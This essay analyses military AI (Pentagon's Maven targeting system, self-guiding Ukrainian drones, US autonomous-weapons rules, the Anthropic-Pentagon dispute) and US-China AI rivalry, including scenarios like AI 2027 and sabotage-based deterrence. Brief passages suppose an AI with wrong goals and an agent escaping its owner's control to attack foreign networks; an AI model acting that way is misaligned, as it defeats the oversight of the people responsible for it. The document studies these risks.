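Supporters of the rapid view count armed forces among the few adopters that matter most, while Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument. In 2026 the US military used AI software to help strike thousands of targets in Iran, and Ukraine flew drones that steer themselves for the last part of an attack. Officials and manufacturers describe both as tools that leave the decision to a person. The dispute is over how meaningful that decision is and how long armies will leave it to people.

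### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence with other military data to help commanders find and choose targets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones for analysing data.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme. Maven took nine years to go from an experiment to a permanent part of the military, but its number of users doubled in under nine months once the war gave people a reason to sign up.

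Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. People could still have examined each target at that pace, since having three officers spend a full hour on every one would occupy only about 43 officers at a time. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war started, in which case the 38 days would reflect how quickly American forces carried out the strikes rather than how quickly people decided on them.

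It is also unclear how much time Maven saves. Stanley and his colleague James Mazol said it speeds up targeting, but gave no before-and-after times. They described it as decision support without explaining at which step a person approves a target. An officer might examine each target just before the strike, which is the ordinary meaning of having a human in the loop, or a commander might approve a list of 300 in the morning and let software work through it, which is closer to approving a policy.

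Faster targeting still depends on supplies and computing power. Stanley said the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, and wondered whether it could sustain such a pace for months or years. Choosing targets faster doesn't increase the supply of missiles. Mazol named computing power as one of the biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

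There is little public evidence that AI makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars of early American use of the technology in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after its introduction and found no sign that AI had reduced it. This weakens the claim that AI makes war more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because more strikes or looser rules could also raise civilian harm.

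In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that a strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike by itself doesn't show what part AI played, since out-of-date intelligence can mislead a person as easily as a program.

### Drones that fly the last 500 metres

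Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers can cut the radio link, and defenders put jammers near what they want to protect, so pilots tend to lose control as the drone nears its target.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone built to get around this, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flies it towards the enemy, selects a target and waits for a red flash on the monitor, which means the drone has locked on. The pilot can then let go of the control stick, and a small onboard computer flies the last 500 metres using image recognition trained on hours of combat footage. In the test NPR watched, the drone flew itself to a dilapidated car moving along a dirt road.

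The autonomous part lasts only 18 seconds, the time it takes to cover 500 metres at 100 km/h. The pilot chooses what to attack, while the computer tracks the target and steers. The software recognises broad classes such as vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the test target was an ordinary car, so the pilot must still judge whether a car is military.

Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone, and Russia has AI-guided drones too. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) also reports growing use. The technology is clearly past the trial stage, but the number of units using it doesn't show what share of attacks it accounts for, since some units may fly far more of these drones than others.

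УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reports that AI can help drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but can't yet fully replace the operator. AI may be vulnerable to decoys, which LB.ua also discusses. To fool the AI, a dummy tank only has to look like a tank on camera, whereas a human pilot may notice that it has left no tracks or hasn't moved for a week.

Machines already travel much further alone when they aren't attacking anything. In October 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot drove 19 km by itself on a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector, the first such run for its unit, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). That is 38 times the distance the attack drone covers alone. But distance is a bad measure of how much an army trusts its machines, because an attack drone that goes wrong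 may kill the wrong people, while a supply robot usually loses its cargo.

### The pressure to hand over more

Jamming gives armies the most direct reason to hand control to software, because a drone that needs no signal can keep operating when signals are jammed. Both sides in Ukraine also avoid radio jamming by flying drones on thin fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control. The cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, so autonomy is the more flexible option.

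Cheap mass production adds an economic reason:

cost per hit = cost of one drone/chance that it hits

Suppose a $500 drone hits its target 30% of the time under jamming, so each hit costs about $1,670. If a $150 guidance unit raises the hit rate to 50%, each hit costs $1,300. The unit raises the drone's price by 30%, so it pays for itself once the hit rate also rises by 30%, to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show why an army will buy a guidance system that still misses half the time. An airline can't tolerate that error rate when handling refunds, but an army mostly loses just the drone when it misses.

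Autonomy also saves labour. A pilot can steer only one drone at a time, but could in principle assign targets to several that guide themselves. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law and sells the drones, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but nothing in the test came close to supporting that number.

Azhnyuk said the same simple image-recognition tools can also let a drone choose a target autonomously. If so, an army could move from today's drones to ones that pick their own targets without a scientific advance, by changing the software and accepting more mistakes.

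Fear of the enemy makes that more likely, because a country that expects to lose without a weapon will accept risks that a peacetime army would spend years studying. NPR also reports a warning from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI may be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country at war should balance survival with ethics.

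In the United States, the president and the defense secretary are pushing the military to adopt AI and autonomous systems. In June, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put one manager in charge of the military's unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

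### Mistaken targets and slow procurement

If drones chose their own targets, their reliability would depend heavily on where they flew. Suppose the software correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones, and attacks everything it classifies as military. The table shows what it would hit.

| Military share of vehicles in the area | Share of attacked vehicles that are civilian |
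|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% |

At the front line, where almost every vehicle belongs to an army, such a drone would rarely attack a civilian. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, half of its victims would be civilians, even though its software is equally accurate in both places. An army could therefore reasonably allow autonomous attacks in an area emptied of civilians long before allowing them near a town. For the same reason, success at Ukraine's front line would be weak evidence that the same weapon was ready for other wars.

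Real conditions would probably be worse than those assumed in the table, because an enemy can learn what the software detects. AI trained on last month's footage may fail when the other side changes its camouflage. A software failure also affects every drone that runs the software, whereas a human pilot's mistake affects only one. Commanders accountable for the results therefore have good reason to want tests against an opponent who adapts.

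Such tests need money and staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two thirds, while a Senate bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons. Less testing could speed up the first deployments but could slow later ones if an untested weapon fails badly and commanders stop trusting other autonomous weapons.

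Procurement is the slow step most familiar to gradualists, and the evidence on its pace is mixed. Myers (2026) reports in *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* that the Army's new command plans to streamline the buying of autonomous systems. Officials were still setting deadlines two months after Hegseth's proposal, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That is quick for a defence ministry, but the new headquarters will have to write doctrine and train units before it changes how many people are in the loop.

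### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive binds only the United States, but by its definition the TFL-1 is semi-autonomous because the pilot picks the target.

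The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with realistic testing and legal review. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack while an operator supervises, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

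The policy therefore specifies who must approve a type of weapon but leaves open whether anyone must approve each attack. Because the policy covers weapons, software like Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire, seems to fall outside the senior review, even though it can influence far more strikes than any single weapon.

The 2023 review process was still in force in July 2026. The Arms Control Association notes that the directive's central phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that the term "autonomous weapons" also lacks a clear definition, and recommends an update.

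The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill in some of the detail in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished in June. The draft would turn the review process into law and require each system to:

- let human operators supervise it and stop it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of how it selected its targets.

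The bill would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

These rules describe a human on the loop, and the committee combined them with a call to "maximize uses" of the technology. They also conflict with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to keep weapons working when the enemy jams their signal. A jammed drone can't receive an order to stop. Engineers could make it abandon the attack whenever it loses its signal, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. Requiring a working off-switch therefore in effect rules out some of the most useful autonomous weapons.

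### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The vagueness of the official limits helps explain why Anthropic tried to write stricter ones into its terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

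American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include the use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. The talks failed, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors doing Pentagon work.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on two separate legal grounds, so the company sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, calling it retaliation against protected speech and "arbitrary and capricious" (Isenberg, 2026, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, and Anthropic said it was considering further review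 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The judges in Washington asked whether the Pentagon had enough reason to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. Neither they nor the other court was deciding whether autonomous weapons are safe or wise. The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations, and Anthropic's side has a serious argument that a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable.

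The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal can delay the use of one product, but probably not the use of the technology as a whole. The drone computer in Ukraine is far simpler than Claude, and Azhnyuk contrasts it with the large models in data centres. A ban on using the most advanced language models in weapons would not affect that drone. It would have more effect on planning software or on coordinating many weapons at once.

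### What Trump and Xi agreed

After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

Bessent's wording in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone attacking a single lorry, but the second probably wouldn't. "Involved" is also vague, since a person can be involved by approving a strike, watching it, or having switched the system on that morning.

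Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview after returning from Shenzhen. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In an earlier, narrower understanding, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in a written statement, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. It was not a formal agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and said so at the same time.

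Agreement is harder to reach on ordinary weapons, because an army can gain from letting them act alone. The United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. They also define autonomous weapons differently. Breaking Defense reports that China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight at all and nobody can shut it off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a promise not to build one would barely constrain either country. Until the two governments explain what they agreed, Bessent's account is evidence that both see some value in the principle, but it reveals very little about what either will build.

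### Approval in seconds

At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, an army could formally keep a human in the loop while the software in practice chose the targets. A clerk who approves four hundred refunds a day faces the same problem of approving decisions too quickly to check them, though with less at stake.

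A quick approval can still be an informed one. The Ukrainian pilot may take only seconds to select a target, but has flown the drone there and is watching the video. An officer who spends five minutes on a recommendation but sees only the evidence the software selected may be less likely to notice an error. More time helps only if the person has some independent way to find out that the machine is wrong. The person also needs to be able to refuse without getting into trouble for slowing things down.

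Sometimes a person decides what a weapon may attack before any target appears. When a ship's crew switches on a system that shoots down incoming missiles, nobody has time to consider each missile, so the captain sets a rule in advance for what the system may shoot at. This is still a human decision, and it works if the rule fits every case that is likely to arise. That is far easier to achieve for missiles over open sea than for cars in a city.

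Armies could measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes in the targets that software proposes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are mistakes. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes let 10 through, and hurried ones who catch 10% let 45 through. If neither group rejects any correct targets, the careful reviewers reject 4% of the list and the hurried ones 0.5%. But a rejection rate of 0.5% could also mean that the software makes few mistakes, so the rate alone doesn't show how careful the reviewers are. Commanders would have to slip known mistakes into training exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

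If reviewers caught almost none of a system's errors, their approval would be a formality, and the army would be close to autonomous operation even if its rules called it something else. The Senate draft's records of how a system selected its targets would help investigators afterwards, but records of how long each reviewer looked, what other evidence they saw and how often they refused would better show whether a person had really made a decision.

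## Rivalry between the United States and China

Getting a new kind of model six months late would do a country very little harm if AI changes the world over decades, but it might decide which country is stronger for a generation if AI soon does its own research. Supporters of the rapid view therefore worry about who builds the most advanced AI first, while supporters of the gradual view care more about who uses it most widely. Governments that accept the rapid view have a reason to hurry, whether or not it is true.

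### How a few months could become decisive

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a closed, heavily protected site. Later that year, China is about two months behind, and some officials argue against pausing even though OpenBrain's newest AI shows signs of having the wrong goals.

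In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they made AI progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.

A lead in AI matters more when progress is faster, because the same number of months produces a larger gap in ability. Suppose one country automates AI research six months before its rival. If automation makes progress ten times faster, then in those six months the leader makes as much progress as would take five years at today's pace.

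| Lead | Progress at today's pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Six months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which corresponds to the middle of the table. Nobody has yet observed an acceleration close to tenfold.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two military advantages that such a lead might bring. The smaller advantage would let a country overpower its rivals with better drones or cyberweapons, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. The larger one, which they call a "strategic monopoly", would let the country also use AI to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent, for example by finding their submarines or making missile defence work. They think either prospect could lead governments to take large risks.

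### Turning a lead into power

The argument holds only if the leader can do something irreversible before its rival catches up. Suppose a superintelligent AI designs a missile defence system that takes three years to build. If the rival gets the same design six months later and builds at the same speed, the leader alone is protected for only six months, because the construction time delays both countries equally. A cyberattack doesn't require a factory, so it is a more plausible way to exploit a short lead, but shutting down a rival's power grid would not remove its nuclear missiles.

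The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this lead did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. A supporter of the rapid view can reply that a few early bombs were much less useful than an AI that speeds up all military research, but these cases show that a government may decline to use a lead.

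Theft could also end a lead overnight, because a trained model is a set of files that a spy could steal, unlike a chip factory. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to resort to sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any country that seemed close to a strategic monopoly could expect others to disable its project, first through covert tampering, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China could watch it by satellite and would not wait for it to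 succeed. They hope the threat of sabotage will produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence, so expecting rapid AI doesn't always mean expecting an unrestrained race.

The rapid camp disagrees about whether sabotage would work, and in *AI 2027* it fails. MAIM also requires more of intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence does, because a government can retaliate after it sees a nuclear attack but would have to sabotage an AI project before it knew how close the project was to success. Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the best visible sign of progress, citing a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its test scores. Anthropic's experience in 2026 weakens their case, because counting chips from a satellite reveals less about who is ahead if better algorithms drive most progress and a leading model needs fewer than 10^26 operations.

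### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. These raise a country's productivity only after spreading through the whole economy, which takes decades. The country that spreads them best gains power, even if another country invented them.

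Ding compares this with the more usual theory that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. His cases cover three industrial revolutions:

- Britain rose in the early 19th century because many trades adopted machinery, helped by institutes that taught mechanics in evening lectures.
- Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories.
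- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to use in more parts of the economy and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

In each case, Ding mainly credits education that produced many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. By this standard, he thinks the United States is better placed than China. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* summarises his reasoning that more American institutions train AI engineers to an adequate standard. Supporters of both theories can therefore agree that the United States is ahead but disagree about what it should do next.

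Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the theory to armies. They studied the military effects of electricity and concluded that general-purpose technologies change war broadly but after a delay, largely by making the rest of the economy more productive. If they are right, AI would strengthen the country with the best industrial base for it, and a single AI-designed superweapon would matter less.

### Is Japan a good precedent for China?

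*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains several objections to Ding, who replied in the same journal. David Kang of the University of Southern California thinks Japan failed to catch up partly because it had too few people, but more because its culture and politics made it unwilling to carry out needed economic reforms. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of America's output per person.

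Ding answers that Japan came close. By his figures, its GDP per person peaked in the early 1990s at about 85% of America's and its total GDP reached 71%, while China's total is now about 65%. But the two Japanese figures can't be based on the same method of comparing prices. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85% of America's GDP per person would give a total of about 43%. The 71% reflects how expensive the yen was at the time. After adjustment for prices, Japan's total was never near America's, which supports Kang's side. On the same basis, China's economy is already larger than America's.

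Ding's other reply is better. He measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its output on its people's welfare and internal security. China is still far behind on efficiency. But the Japanese case is weaker evidence for the diffusion theory than it seems, because population explains part of the result.

Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to attempts to identify them early by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. The objection is now much weaker for AI, because people already use the same models for law, programming and mathematics.

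Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can drive its own spread. Unlike electricity, which could not train electricians, an AI agent that writes software can do some of the work of connecting AI to a company's systems. That would make the number of human engineers matter less and the number of chips matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this shift, and think chips will become "the currency of economic power" because a country can use them to run more AI workers. If they are right, Ding has correctly explained the past but misidentified the resource that will be scarce in the future.

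The economic data favour Ding so far, because AI is spreading through firms much more slowly than it is improving. But his theory is about very long periods, so a few years of data on AI use aren't enough to predict which country will win. If China's economy grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, it would need about 22 years to go from 65% of America's GDP to parity.

### The gap in models and in chips

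The best open-weight models are Chinese, so AISI's estimate that open models trail the best models by four to six months suggests roughly how far China lags. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, American models can finish tasks about two to three times as long as Chinese models can. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because companies in both countries may hold back their best work. A lag this short matters little on Ding's theory. On the rapid view it is dangerous, because the leader would be tempted to exploit its advantage and afraid of losing it.

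In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council called for new smart devices, AI agents and similar tools to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The targets show that the government wants AI to spread, but meeting them would be a poor measure of how far it has spread. A phone with an AI assistant could count towards the 70% even if its owner never gave the assistant any work.

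American policy has concentrated on chips. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) recounts that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has both tightened and loosened the restrictions since then, and by June 2026 American officials had authorised the sale of about a million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. If Nvidia delivers them all, they would expand China's AI computing power by 250% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis cited in Smart AI Trends' *AI Export Rules Split the Global Chip Market in Two* (2026).

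A government that expected a decisive lead in AI within two years would be unlikely to allow sales of older chips to China, though it might if it thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Meanwhile, Chinese suppliers are growing. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips by the end of 2026, according to AI Central (2026), and China's largest internet companies have placed bulk orders. Chip counts are a poor guide to computing power, since one Nvidia chip may do the work of several weaker ones.

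Ding would rather the United States focus on "running fast" than on restricting China's access. He argues that American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking out. He also argues that turning away Chinese students would be self-destructive, because many of them become the engineers that diffusion depends on. This advice is sound if AI takes decades to matter. But if AI research is about to automate itself, new engineers would graduate too late, while a chip shortage would slow China immediately.

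### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on the most sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

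Other advanced models and agents would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, says officials would use criteria that include training with more than 10^26 operations, having more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ranking among the ten most capable models in the world. Some leading models, including some of Anthropic's, would not meet the training criterion, but they might meet the ranking one.

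The exceptions to China's AI export controls matter at least as much as the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover running a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Companies that publish their models openly would get licences almost automatically, and technology that is already public would need none. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed the new registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

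China's new export rules will at first mainly give Beijing more information about what leaves the country. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Officials could later use the same system to refuse licences. For now, they seem to want foreign customers for Chinese AI while keeping sensitive data and chip designs in China.

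China's commerce ministry says its proposed revision of export controls is routine and targets no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Regulators had been consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since at least July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), so the draft was not a hasty response to any one event.

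The two governments have retaliated quickly before. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the trade scholar Cui, describes an American rule of 29 September 2025 that extended existing restrictions to any company at least half owned by businesses on certain blacklists. Ten days later China announced its own controls, including some on equipment for producing rare earths, which many electronic products need. MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal* reports that the United States then delayed its rule until 9 November 2026. China suspended its measures after the deal, but the law firm Pillsbury warned that the legal framework for those measures remained in place. Governments bargain like this over ordinary goods too, so the exchange is weak evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon.

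### Which theory fits their behaviour?

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited the United States, the two countries agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the plan included a channel for AI incidents. China published its draft export controls on AI technology the following month.

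| | If leaders expect a decisive lead | If leaders expect slow diffusion | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Deny the rival every useful chip | Sell chips and train more engineers | The US blocks some chips and licenses others |
| Models | Keep the best ones secret | Spread them to win users | China eases open release but restricts sensitive models |
| Rival projects | Spy on them and sabotage them | Mostly leave them alone | Covert action might not be visible |
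| Talks | Agree on inspections | Bargain over trade | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |

Neither column matches the two governments' behavior well. Both treat AI as strategically important, but neither acts as though a few months will settle everything. Outsiders can hardly test the third row. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong on their own, so a company might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

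An incident channel would be useful under either theory. If an AI agent escaped its owner's control and attacked foreign networks, a quick explanation could keep the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. Agreeing to inspections would be stronger evidence that the two governments feared a decisive lead, because each would have to reveal valuable secrets in order to inspect the other.

Leaders' actions are also an imperfect guide to what they believe. A president may expect rapid AI progress and still license chip exports because Nvidia wants the revenue, or expect slow progress and still restrict exports to look tough.

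### Can belief in a race start one?

Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, argued in 1993 that people would do anything to build superintelligence first because they had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini point out a circularity in such arguments. The more people believe AI will soon transform the world, the more pressure they feel to be first, and the faster they build and deploy it.

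A simple calculation shows how this could happen with no change in the technology. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that being first is decisive. Rushing raises its chance of being first by g, and v is how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, compared with a catastrophe that harms everyone. Rushing seems worthwhile if:

p × g × v > added risk of catastrophe

Suppose g is 30%, v is 0.5 and rushing adds a 5% risk of catastrophe. For a government that puts p at 10%, the left side is 1.5%, which is less than the added risk, so it stays cautious. For one that puts p at 50%, the left side is 7.5%, so it rushes. If its rival reasons the same way and also rushes, neither becomes more likely to be first, but both have made catastrophe more likely.

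The 5% figure is invented, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of 10% or more. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree that belief is the main cause. They argue that armed forces see AI that can hack or act autonomously as valuable in itself, so a promise to stop would fail unless each side could check that the other was keeping it. Fear can also slow a race, because a government has reason to hold back if it expects to be sabotaged or to lose control of its own AI.

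Supporters of the gradual view answer that belief speeds up some steps much more than others. A frightened government can buy chips, shorten safety tests and order every department to use AI, but its staff would still have to learn which of the AI's answers to trust. The jump in Maven's users around the war with Iran suggests that urgency speeds up adoption. But that was an actual war, and a count of users doesn't show how well they used the system.

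The effect of expectations about AI progress would be easiest to detect in the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If companies and armies test equally risky systems for fewer weeks after a rival's announcement, competition is speeding up deployment. To separate the effect of expectations from ordinary commercial pressure, researchers would also have to compare organisations that face the same rivals but expect AI to advance at different speeds.
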